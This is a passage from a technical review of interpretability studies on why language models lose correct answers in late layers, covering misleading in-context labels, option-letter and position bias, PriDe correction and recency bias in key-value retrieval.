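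Removing only the late attention heads helped GPT-J as much as removing whole layers, while removing only the late MLPs hardly helped. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy labels from similar examples, which they call false induction heads. For a new text $x$ and examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they scored each head $h$ by

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

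where $c$ is the true class, $m$ the number of labels and $\mathrm{Att}^h$ the attention from the end of the prompt to a label. In a toy task with false labels, the word "beet" follows examples in which "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" all have the label "sport". A head with a high score attends to those three labels and largely ignores the labels of animals.

The researchers used only the toy task to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Setting these heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, and it reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the five heads also raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. These results are causal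 evidence from prompts on which the model fails, which most of the patching experiments on option letters don't provide.

However, the result doesn't carry over directly to option letters. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset of film reviews, accuracy in the middle layers was no better than chance. A model can match the word "Positive" to a review regardless of how the examples are labeled, but "A" gets its meaning only from the prompt. A multiple-choice question defines each letter in its option list, so the correct letter could still appear in the middle layers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

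### Eight examples with the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes an apparently more dramatic reversal. The model reads short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". In the misleading condition, all eight examples are labeled "cat" and the new description is of a dog. In the control condition, the examples have a balanced mix of labels.

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, logit-lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 in both conditions. It then fell to 0% by layer 14 in the misleading condition and ended at 49% in the control. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and overwrites it in its upper layers.

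The fall in the control needs a separate explanation, because its labels don't favour "cat". Its accuracy at the output averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so the model must have done very well in some runs and very badly in others. The order of the examples may explain this. In another of Liu's tests, changing one example to the correct label raised accuracy from 0 to 100% if that example came last, but had no effect if it came first. If the model mostly copies the last label, a shuffled balanced list will make it answer "dog" about half the time. Late layers would then favour recent labels in both conditions, and the model would not be classifying animals properly even in the control.

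The mid-layer figure is also less informative than it looks, because every test item is a dog. Accuracy here is the share of items for which "dog" is more probable than "cat". Let $e$ be $+1$ for a description of a dog and $-1$ for a description of a cat, and suppose that the lens reads

$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = b + s\,e$$

With $b = 0$ and $s = 2$, the state distinguishes the animals. With $b = 2$ and $s = 0$, it favours "dog" whatever the description. Both settings give 100% on dogs, with or without misleading labels, but on cats the first would give 100% and the second 0%.

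So a constant preference for "dog" could produce the entire mid-layer result. Liu argues that comparing the conditions removes any systematic error of the lens, since both use the same lens and target word. That argument supports the difference between the conditions in upper layers, but not the claim that layers 9 to 11 contain the correct answer. Liu also tested the model on cats after eight examples labelled "dog", but reports only the output. In a version of the task with four possible labels, this Llama labelled none of those cats correctly. Reading layers 9 to 11 on those prompts, or using Halawi and colleagues' calibrated accuracy on a mixture of cats and dogs, would settle whether the mid-layer result reflects the correct answer or a constant preference for "dog".

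Liu also used activation patching, copying attention outputs at the last token from the control run into the misleading run for the same description. Patching the five most effective layers together (14, 9, 15, 7 and 10) recovered 89.2% of the gap between the two runs in the probability of "dog", although no single layer recovered more than 6.7%. Three of these layers come before the accuracy starts to fall. Full recovery would only return the model to the control, where it is right about half the time. The patches therefore show that attention at these layers transmits much of the effect of the labels in the examples, but not that the model had identified a dog from its description, since the control prompt also contains the label "dog", which attention heads can copy.

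Ablation partly restored the correct answer in GPT-J, but not in Pythia 1B. When Liu removed the heads that most directly favoured "cat" from Pythia 1B, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy in the control fell. Liu suggests that other heads take over when these are missing.

### Counting letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report that models can lose a correct answer in late layers even without misleading examples in the prompt. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The model outputs the count as a digit instead of choosing a lettered option, so it doesn't have to link an answer to a letter.

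The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 1 in most cases, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly. But linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. If a probe with 80% accuracy and the model had faced the same questions, the probe would have been right on at least 70% of the model's errors, since the model was right on a third of all questions. This is a rough estimate because the probes were also tested on words without the letter.

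At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B was lower, below 80% at every layer. Datta and colleagues infer that some of the information is lost between the word and the answer position. If so, incomplete transfer would cause part of the failure, and a late override could explain only the rest.

It's also uncertain whether the models had counted anything. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter. If the state at "apple" represents the word's spelling, a linear probe for p can add up the p's itself. Using different words for training and testing prevents the probe from memorising counts, but not from learning to add up letters. Testing the probe for p on prompts that ask about another letter would help. If it did equally well, it would probably be reading the word's spelling and not the model's answer.

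To find where the correct count loses out, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers and used the logit lens to track the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct count})$$

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer increased this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9 and the MLP in the last layer by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, almost all of the late increase. Datta and colleagues interpret these increases as suppression of the correct count.

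The gap can widen even if the same count stays more probable throughout. Suppose that after one layer, "1" has a probability of 15% and the correct "2" has 5%, with the rest on words that are not counts. If later layers move probability from those words to digits, the two might end at 60% and 20%. The gap grows from 10 to 40 points, but both probabilities have quadrupled and "1" has been three times as probable as "2" throughout. An override would require "2" to be more probable first, and the reported increases don't show how often it was.

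Their patching experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers used only prompt pairs where the model favoured the correct count on the clean prompt. Copying the clean activations of a late head in Qwen 2.5 3B (layer 32, head 4) lowered the correct count's score by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. So this head can work against the correct answer even when the model answers correctly. Datta and colleagues did not test whether removing such components when the model answers wrongly restores the correct count, and they leave repairs to future work.

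### Ordinary multiple-choice questions

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four models 100 lettered questions from each of four datasets, with no examples in the prompt. The datasets were CommonsenseQA, QASC (science questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. They define the "hard decision layer" as the layer at which the model's final answer rises most in the average ranking. In Qwen3 4B, this was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 18 of 32, except on SuperGPQA, where it was layer 23.

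Before this layer, the correct letter ranked first on about a quarter of the questions, as expected by chance (Mistral 7B did better on two datasets). Accuracy jumped at this layer, then rose further by the output in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on QASC, accuracy was 28% before the layer, 59% at the layer and 74% at the output. Accuracy would fall if late layers often reversed correct decisions without correcting as many wrong ones.

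Accuracy fell clearly only for Llama on SuperGPQA, from 41 to 32%. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if nine correct answers became wrong and no wrong ones became correct (p = 0.004), but could easily explain the fall if 24 became wrong and 15 became correct (p = 0.2). After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on this dataset instead rose from 31 to 40% between the hard decision layer, now layer 18, and the output.

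Averages can hide such changes even where accuracy rises. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal don't report the number of changes per question, but they give the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rank that the final answer had at the hard decision layer. These put limits on how many answers changed afterwards. If $n_2$, $n_3$ and $n_4$ are the numbers of questions on which the final answer was still second, third or fourth, then for 100 questions

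$$n_2 + 2n_3 + 3n_4 = 100(\mu - 1), \qquad n_2 + 4n_3 + 9n_4 = 100\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - 1)^2\right]$$

For Llama on QASC, $\mu$ is 1.42 and $\sigma$ is 0.62, so the right-hand sides are 42 and about 56. The whole-number solutions have 35 to 37 questions on which the leading option changed after layer 18. Let $x$ be the number of questions that went from correct to wrong and $y$ the number that went from wrong to correct. Since accuracy rose by 15 points, $y - x = 15$, and since $x + y$ is at most 37, $x$ is at most 11. Up to 11 of Llama's 26 errors on QASC could therefore be late reversals of a correct preference, even though its average accuracy improved a great deal. The same calculation for both models gives:

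| Model | Dataset | Correct at the decision layer | Correct at the output | Leading option changed later | Errors that had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 87 | 86 | 1 | 1 of 14 |
| Qwen | QASC | 70 | 72 | 4 | 0–1 of 28 |
| Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 58 | 61 | 7 | 0–2 of 39 |
| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 40 | 41 | 4 | 0–1 of 59 |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 63 | 80 | 32–38 | 0–10 of 20 |
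| Llama | QASC | 59 | 74 | 35–37 | 0–11 of 26 |
| Llama | MMLU-Pro | 45 | 59 | 47–61 | 0–23 of 41 |
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 41 | 32 | 31–40 | 9–24 of 68 |

(The last column assumes that the first accuracy is for the decision layer itself. One caption in the paper describes it that way, but another describes it as an average over that layer and all later ones.)

The correct letter led at layer 25 in at most 5 of Qwen's 140 errors, so late overrides of a correct letter preference can explain very few of its mistakes. For Llama, the count is between 9 and 68 of 155 errors, a range too wide to support a conclusion.

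*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) describes a pattern similar to Qwen's in a model that answers questions about sound. It examines 73 clips that the model understood correctly from the audio but got wrong from its own written caption alone. Most of the wrong answers became the model's top choice early, at roughly the depth where correct answers usually emerge, and remained so. In these cases, the captions had left out the sound needed to answer correctly, so later layers had no correct answer to override.

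Applying the lens to option letters can miss a preference for the correct option that the model lost in an earlier layer. Wong and colleagues found that their models represent the chosen option by its position before they represent its letter. If a model picked the third option and then switched to the first before any letter was ahead, the lens would show only A. Late layers also contribute to the choice of symbol. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy on QASC rose from 57% at layer 25 to 77% at the output. With letters, it rose from 70% to 72% between the same two points.

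### Criteria for a late-layer override

Researchers could easily make the missing count by recording, for each question, which option leads at an intermediate layer and which one the model outputs. They should choose the layer using separate questions, because if they search enough layers on the same questions, the correct letter will lead at one of them by chance. Suppose a model makes 300 errors. At the chosen layer, the option it later outputs leads in 120 of them, the correct option in another 120, and each of the other two options in 30. If the correct option led only by chance, it should also lead in about 30. The excess of 90 would suggest that many of these errors began with a preference for the correct answer.

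Some overridden correct preferences could be near ties that small later changes tipped one way or the other, so researchers also need to count the correct outputs for which a wrong option had been ahead. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied this reverse case, using pairs of short texts that differ in a negation or in who did what to whom. The models often preferred the wrong answer in the middle layers, and late layers corrected it. When Deng removed what the last 15% of layers add in a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. On the who-did-what pairs, the removal changed 29.3% of answers in the third of items with the strongest wrong preference in the middle layers, compared with 3.4% in the third with the weakest.

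Researchers could test for overrides by running the same ablation on wrong answers. Removing the late contributions should restore the correct option mainly where it had a strong lead in the middle layers, and removing random components should not. Researchers would also have to count the correct answers that the ablation makes wrong. In Llama on QASC, going back to layer 18 on every question would make 15 more answers wrong than it would correct.

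An apparent intermediate lead can also be an artefact of the lens. Deng checked for this by inserting the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue from it. In Llama, the average wrong preference was 0.72 by the logit lens but only 0.023 by this test. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompts reduced the wrong preference, but it reappeared with a tuned lens trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first tuned lens had learned to remove the effect it was supposed to measure.

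Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, come closer to a case-by-case test, with models that answer questions about images. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as that a red car is blue. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the text agreed with the image, so the model could evidently see the answer. For each layer, they compared the two answers by

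$$\mathrm{MDR}^{(\ell)} = \log \frac{P^{(\ell)}(\text{image answer})}{P^{(\ell)}(\text{text answer})}$$

In one 7-billion-parameter model, this value was positive on average in the early and middle layers of failed cases and turned negative in late ones. It shifted towards the text in 85% of failures, and shifted towards the image or held steady in 89% of the correct answers to conflicting prompts. But these percentages alone don't show an override, because a failure is defined here as an answer that follows the text. Even if the middle layers had no preference, every failure would show a shift towards the text and every success a shift towards the image. The share of failures in which the image answer had been clearly ahead before the shift would be more informative.

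Their repair provides better evidence. It finds the layer at which the model's predictions change most abruptly, takes the leading answer there, and compares its probability $p$ at that layer with its final probability $p_{\text{final}}$. The earlier logits then enter the output with the weight

$$\lambda = p\left(1 - \min\!\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{final}}}{p}\right)\right)$$

If "red" falls from 80% to 20%, $\lambda$ is 0.6, so the earlier layer contributes 60% of the new logits. If "red" stays at 80%, $\lambda$ is zero and the output doesn't change. The method raised accuracy on prompts with conflicting text by up to 9.4 points. It doesn't use the answer key, and the gain suggests that the answers it restores are right more often than the ones it displaces. As in the experiments with false examples, though, the wrong answers came from the prompt.

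For lettered questions, researchers would also have to move the options around, to tell an override from a preference for a letter or position.

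## Preferences for a letter, a position or the latest value

Moving the options helps because a preference for a letter stays with the letter while the contents change places. Suppose the planet question lists Jupiter, Mercury, Venus and Mars in that order, which makes B the correct letter. From their contents alone, the four options score 1.2, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The model also adds an offset of 1.1 to whatever stands at A and 0.2 to whatever stands at D. Jupiter then gets 2.3 and Mercury 2.0, so the model answers A although Mercury's content scores highest. Rotating the contents through the letters gives three more prompts:

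| Contents of A, B, C and D | Score of A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Mercury, Venus, Mars | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A, Jupiter |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | A, Mercury |
| Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Mercury | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | D, Mercury |
| Mars, Jupiter, Mercury, Venus | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | C, Mercury |

Each planet receives each offset once, so the mean offset is 0.325 for all four. Mercury averages 2.325, Jupiter 1.525, Venus 0.825 and Mars 0.625. Mercury's lead over Jupiter is now 0.8, the same as its lead in content.

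An offset can only reverse a preference smaller than itself. If Mercury's content had scored 2.4, the model would have answered B in the original order too. But a model that always answers A also chooses a different planet when the order changes, so such a change doesn't show that a model preferred the correct planet.

### PriDe

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, turned this arithmetic into a correction called PriDe. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a probability for the content that stands there. In logarithms the two parts add up, as in the example. Averaging the log-probability of letter $d_i$ over the $n$ rotations $I$ of a question gives every letter the same contribution from the contents, and what remains is the prior:

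$$\log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I) + \text{constant}$$

The columns in the table above average 2.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the mean content score of 1.0 gives offsets of 1.1, 0, 0 and 0.2, which correspond to a prior of 48% for A, 16% each for B and C, and 20% for D. The calculation doesn't use the answer key.

PriDe runs all the rotations only for a small share of the questions and averages their priors. For every other question, it divides the observed probabilities by this average. With four options and a share of 5%, the model processes only 15% more prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models of the time, and the correction always turned more wrong answers into correct ones than the reverse. It mostly changed low-confidence answers, typically to the model's original second choice. Both results fit an offset that decides between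 options with similar probabilities.

The method assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect how the model scores their contents, and that the prior is similar across questions. The second assumption held fairly well across subjects, although accuracy could fall slightly when the prior came from a very different subject.

PriDe corrects the model's answers using only its output probabilities. The bias terms of the knowledge probes in earlier sections can learn the same correction, so PriDe's corrected answers are a stricter baseline for those probes than the model's raw output.

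### Letter or place

In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so a bias for or against A could come from the letter or from the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the percentage the model answered correctly in each group, and took the standard deviation of these percentages. On MMLU it was 5.5 points in the ordinary format. When they shuffled the letters, which would spread the effect of a position preference evenly over them, it was still 5.1. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option. They conclude that the preference is mainly for letters.

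This holds less well for other models. Without letters, Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced preference for certain positions, and the imbalance in Llama 2 13B and 70B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge grew slightly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that preferences for letters and positions can partly cancel each other out. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports something comparable in models that write questions. Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B. When the researchers removed the labels, the correct answers moved towards the first position.

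### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still have such preferences when they answer directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table shows the difference between the best and the worst place, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
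|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With about 14,000 questions for each position, the standard error of each accuracy is below half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the larger differences. In the same kind of test, Zheng and colleagues measured 27 points for Llama 30B and 13 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

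Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The column for direct answers supports this only for the smallest model, since the difference is nearly twice as large for Qwen3 235B as for the 8B version. Written reasoning reduces bias more clearly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became even less biased in its long-reasoning mode. A model that writes "Mercury has the shortest year" before it answers only has to find the matching letter, so an offset is less likely to decide the answer. But reasoning hardly helped gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, and five worked examples raised the difference for GPT-5.2 from 3.6 to 8.1 points. With step-by-step prompts in other languages, the difference reached 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3 32B in Arabic.

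Experiments that read the activations at the answer position mostly use direct answers, where the preference is often largest. A 12-point difference in accuracy means that the model gets at least 12% of the questions right with the correct answer in one position and wrong with it in another. The correct answer could be recoverable from the activations for some of these questions, as in the Mercury example. But a model with no information about the answers to 12% of the questions would show the same difference if it answered A to all of them.

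The favoured letter varies between models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D, while a question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions. The second count overstates the preference, because D was the right answer to at least 14 of those 22 questions (the system got only eight of the 50 wrong), and a balanced answer key would have D right about 12.5 times in total. On a separate development set, asking each question with its options in three different orders and taking a majority vote changed two answers, both from wrong to correct.

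### Where GPT-2 gets its preference for A

A late letter offset can look like an override, so it matters where the offset arises. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) looks for it in the four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), using only questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 98% of its ARC-Challenge questions, and the other three sizes did so on 55 to 92%.

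The search relies on a way of splitting up the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where training has set the vectors $v_n$ and the prompt determines the weights $k_n$:

$$m = \sum_n k_n v_n$$

Li and Gao first used the logit lens to find the layers whose MLPs favoured A over the correct letter. These layers were near the end of the network. They then took the ten terms in these layers with the largest magnitude at the last token, and kept those that raised A's logit over 4 more than they raised the correct letter's. In GPT-2 Large, one vector in layer 34 met this criterion in all five datasets.

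Li and Gao then applied the output layer to the vectors themselves. The vector from GPT-2 Large mainly favours "A" and "An", and one from GPT-2 Medium favours "a", "an", "another" and "something". GPT-2 may therefore answer A partly because "A" is a common English word. The preference for A also appeared when they filled the questions with random characters or words, so it doesn't depend on the questions making sense.

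They also report that the last one or two layers favour the correct letter over A, but not by enough to offset the earlier layers. Since A was never correct in these tests, a general push away from A would produce the same result, even if those layers had no information about which other letter was correct.

To remove the preference, Li and Gao changed the vector itself. With $w_A$ and $w_{\text{correct}}$ for the directions of the two letters in the output layer, the edit is

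$$v \leftarrow v - w_A + 8\,w_{\text{correct}}$$

Accuracy on questions that the models had wrongly answered with A then rose to 100% for GPT-2 Small on all five datasets, including commonsense questions with five options. This rise can't come from knowledge that the preference had masked, because the last term adds the direction of the correct letter, taken from the answer key, with eight times the weight of the part that removes A. One dataset has two options, and B is always correct, so suppressing A would be enough for a perfect score. An edit that only subtracted $w_A$ would be more informative, because any accuracy above 33% on four-option questions would then suggest that the offset had outweighed a correct preference.

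Attention heads also contribute, though changing a single one had less effect. In GPT-2 Medium, Li and Gao swapped one head's attention to A with its attention to the correct letter. This swap, which also requires the answer key, corrected only 22% of the ARC-Challenge errors and 1% of the commonsense errors in their evaluation sets, but 91% of the errors on the two-option dataset.

The same kinds of components exist in Llama 2 7B, a larger and newer model than GPT-2. *UniBias* (2024) reports MLP vectors and attention heads in this model that favour one option letter whatever the correct answer is.

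### Labels and the heads that copy them

An offset adds the same amount to a letter each time, but labels can also affect how reliably a model selects any option. The image-question study *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measured this in Qwen2.5-VL's copying heads. Its measure is the margin between the largest and the second-largest attention weight on the option labels, summed over the heads. On a benchmark called V*Bench, the results were:

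| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1 |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6 |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7 |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5 |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3 |

The correlation is 0.93 across the five label sets, and it is equally high on a second dataset with four of them. With so few points, the p-values are about 0.02 and 0.07. The researchers rotated the order of the options, so a preference for one position is an unlikely cause. Greek letter names are rare as option labels, but the model did better with them than with numbers, which suggests that familiarity is not the only factor. The correlation doesn't establish that weaker attention causes the errors, since the margin could also shrink because the model is less confident about which option is right.

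Labels can also cause errors earlier, when the prompt is tokenized. Some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the letter the model has to output never appears as a separate token in the prompt. Label formats that were merged this way lowered accuracy by 43 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 18 in Qwen2-VL, but not in Qwen2.5-VL.

### Returning a value from earlier in the prompt

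A preference can also attach to whatever came last, which is called recency bias. UniBias found heads in Llama 2 7B that consistently attend to the last of several examples in the prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, study a related failure with prompts such as this one:

```
KEY1 = [apple]
(256 tokens of filler)
KEY2 = [banana]
(256 tokens of filler)
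What is KEY1?
KEY1 = [
```

The correct answer is "apple". In a second task, one key receives three values in turn, and the question asks for the first. The answer is always one of about 50 short words, each a single token. In the main experiments, the filler also repeats the competing word, here "banana", 12 times.

Karim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If the most probable token is not one of the 50 words, the model has failed to answer. If it is one of them but not the right one, the model has answered with the wrong value. With $z$ for the logits, $C$ for the set of candidate words and $V$ for the correct one, they measure

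$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x), \qquad \text{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

Suppose the logits are 6 for "apple", 8 for "banana" and 7 for a line break. The GateGap is 1 and the ValueGap is −2, so the model outputs the wrong word. If the line break's logit were 9, the GateGap would be −1 and the error would count as a failure to answer, even though "banana" would still have a higher logit than "apple".

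On the first task with 256 filler tokens, 65% of the base model Qwen 2.5 3B's errors were wrong words. Karim and colleagues conclude that most errors are wrong choices when these tasks are hard, but the proportion depends heavily on the filler. When the filler was a single meaningless token repeated, only 21% of the errors were wrong words and the rest were failures to answer. Multiple-choice tests that compare only the four letter logits can't detect failures to answer.

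The results for different fillers also give some evidence of recency bias. With the monotonous filler and 256 tokens per stretch, "apple" was the most probable of the 50 words in only 7% of prompts. In a version with a single key and 512 filler tokens, the correct word was the most probable in 29%. The correct value is about equally far back in both versions, so the later assignment of "banana" probably accounts for much of the difference. Distance alone also causes many errors.

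### What the probe recovers on error trials

In the central experiment, a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream identified the correct word in 73.9% of the trials in which Qwen 2.5 3B named a wrong one, compared with 2% for guessing among 50 words. The main text describes a probe trained on the errors, but the appendix describes one trained on half of all trials and tested on the errors in the other half. If the appendix is right, the test included about 205 errors, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. The probe had only about eight training prompts per word, so it can hardly have learned a complicated rule, and the residual stream probably contained the correct word in a fairly direct form.

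But 2% is too low a standard for concluding that the model had the answer and didn't use it, because the prompt assigns only two words to keys. If the state recorded both words without marking which belonged to KEY1, a probe that chose between them at random would be right half the time. A probe could do even better by learning to pick the word that occurred once, since the requested value is always the first one in the template and the filler repeats only the other. It could do this even if nothing in the state linked that word to the question.

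The second task supports this concern. Its prompts assign three words, and the probe found the correct one on 35.4% of the errors, close to the 33% expected from picking one of the three at random. So this result doesn't show that the state marked which value came first. With 512 filler tokens per stretch, the probe's accuracy fell to 12.4% on this task and to 39.0% on the first.

Karim and colleagues also express their claim in terms of information. They compare the mutual information between the correct word and the hidden state with that between the correct word and the output. If the first is larger, the model has not used everything available to it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A state that contains an unmarked pair of words narrows 50 possibilities to two, which is worth

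$$\ln 50 - \ln 2 \approx 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

out of a possible 3.9. If the model then outputs "banana", it conveys almost nothing about which word was right. The calculation reports a large unused surplus, yet the state doesn't contain the fact needed to choose "apple".

The correct word may also have ranked high in the model's output. In a comparable run, its logit was on average only about 1 below that of the highest-scoring wrong word. If it was often ranked second, taking the model's second choice would recover many of the same answers without a probe, as discussed earlier for error trials.

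### Pseudo-priors

To measure how strongly the rest of the prompt pulls the model towards a wrong value, Karim and colleagues remove the evidence and leave everything else in place. They replace "apple" with the placeholder "[REDACTED]" and record how often the model still gives the right word. They call this probability the pseudo-prior, $\tilde{p}$. To reach a success rate of $p$, the model needs at least this much information from the evidence:

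$$p \ln\frac{p}{\tilde{p}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tilde{p}}$$

For a pseudo-prior of 5% and a success rate of 90%, this comes to 2.38 nats (the paper gives 2.25).

PriDe and the pseudo-prior estimate a similar quantity, but PriDe keeps the answer contents and averages out their effect over the letters, while the pseudo-prior deletes them. For the planet question, the second method would replace all four planets with placeholders and record the probability of each letter. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholder can itself affect the model. When they used pseudo-priors to check steps of written reasoning, the average estimate in one setting ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, depending on how they removed the evidence.

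### Patching and restating the value

The researchers tested this with activation patching, using pairs of prompts with the same keys and values but different filler. The clean prompt had random filler, while the corrupted one repeated the competing word and led the model to answer wrongly. In the last eight layers, they copied the output of one attention module or MLP at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured how much of the correct word's lead over the competing word this restored. Like the ablations of Halawi and colleagues, this test intervenes on the model in cases where it answers wrongly.

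Copying the output of a single late attention module recovered at most 18% of the difference between the runs in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and 36% in Gemma 2 2B. The repeated competitor therefore interferes partly by changing what late attention heads bring to the answer position.

Replacing the corrupted run's last MLP output with the clean run's made matters worse by 20% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma, but helped slightly in Llama. The Qwen and Gemma results suggest that the corrupted run's own MLP output favoured the correct word more than the clean run's did. Karim and colleagues conclude instead that late MLPs corrupt the correct answer. These MLPs may reduce the lead of whichever word is ahead, which is "apple" in the clean run and "banana" in the corrupted run. In the corrupted run, they would then counteract the error.

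Removing single heads from Gemma on the second task gave a clearer result. Removing one head in layer 25 raised the correct word's logit relative to its competitor's by an average of 0.51, while removing one in layer 22 lowered it by an average of 0.32. The layer 25 head thus contributes to the wrong answers, and the layer 22 head counteracts them. These averages don't show how many answers became correct.

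Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler produced the largest improvement. With 1,024 filler tokens per stretch, Qwen's score on the first task rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. On the second task, it rose from 0 to 76%. With 2,048 tokens, Llama stayed near zero on the second task and mostly failed to give any of the candidate words.

The restatement shows that the model can interpret the question and copy a nearby value, but not that it had retained the original value, because the prompt now supplies that value again, several times and close to the end. A model that always returned the most recently assigned value would also score almost perfectly. Karim and colleagues define two controls, restating something irrelevant and restating the wrong value, but report results only for the correct restatement. In a more natural task with notes and shuffled options,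 restating the answer raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 33% to 100% even without filler, so the benefit can't come only from a shorter distance.

All of these prompts contain the answer as a word to be copied. A multiple-choice question about planets also lists the right word, but the model needs factual knowledge to choose it, and a probe that decodes "Mercury" at the answer position may have detected only that Mercury was on the list. The experiments therefore test the last step, selecting one available value over another, and the synthetic filler makes that step unusually hard.

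A better test of the probe would ask for KEY2 in half of the prompts, with the two assignments in either order and the filler repeating each word equally often. The probe could then no longer identify the requested value from its position or frequency, and could exceed 50% only if the state contained some link between the value and the question. This test would also measure recency bias, because a model that favours the latest value would do well when the question asked for the key assigned last, and badly otherwise.
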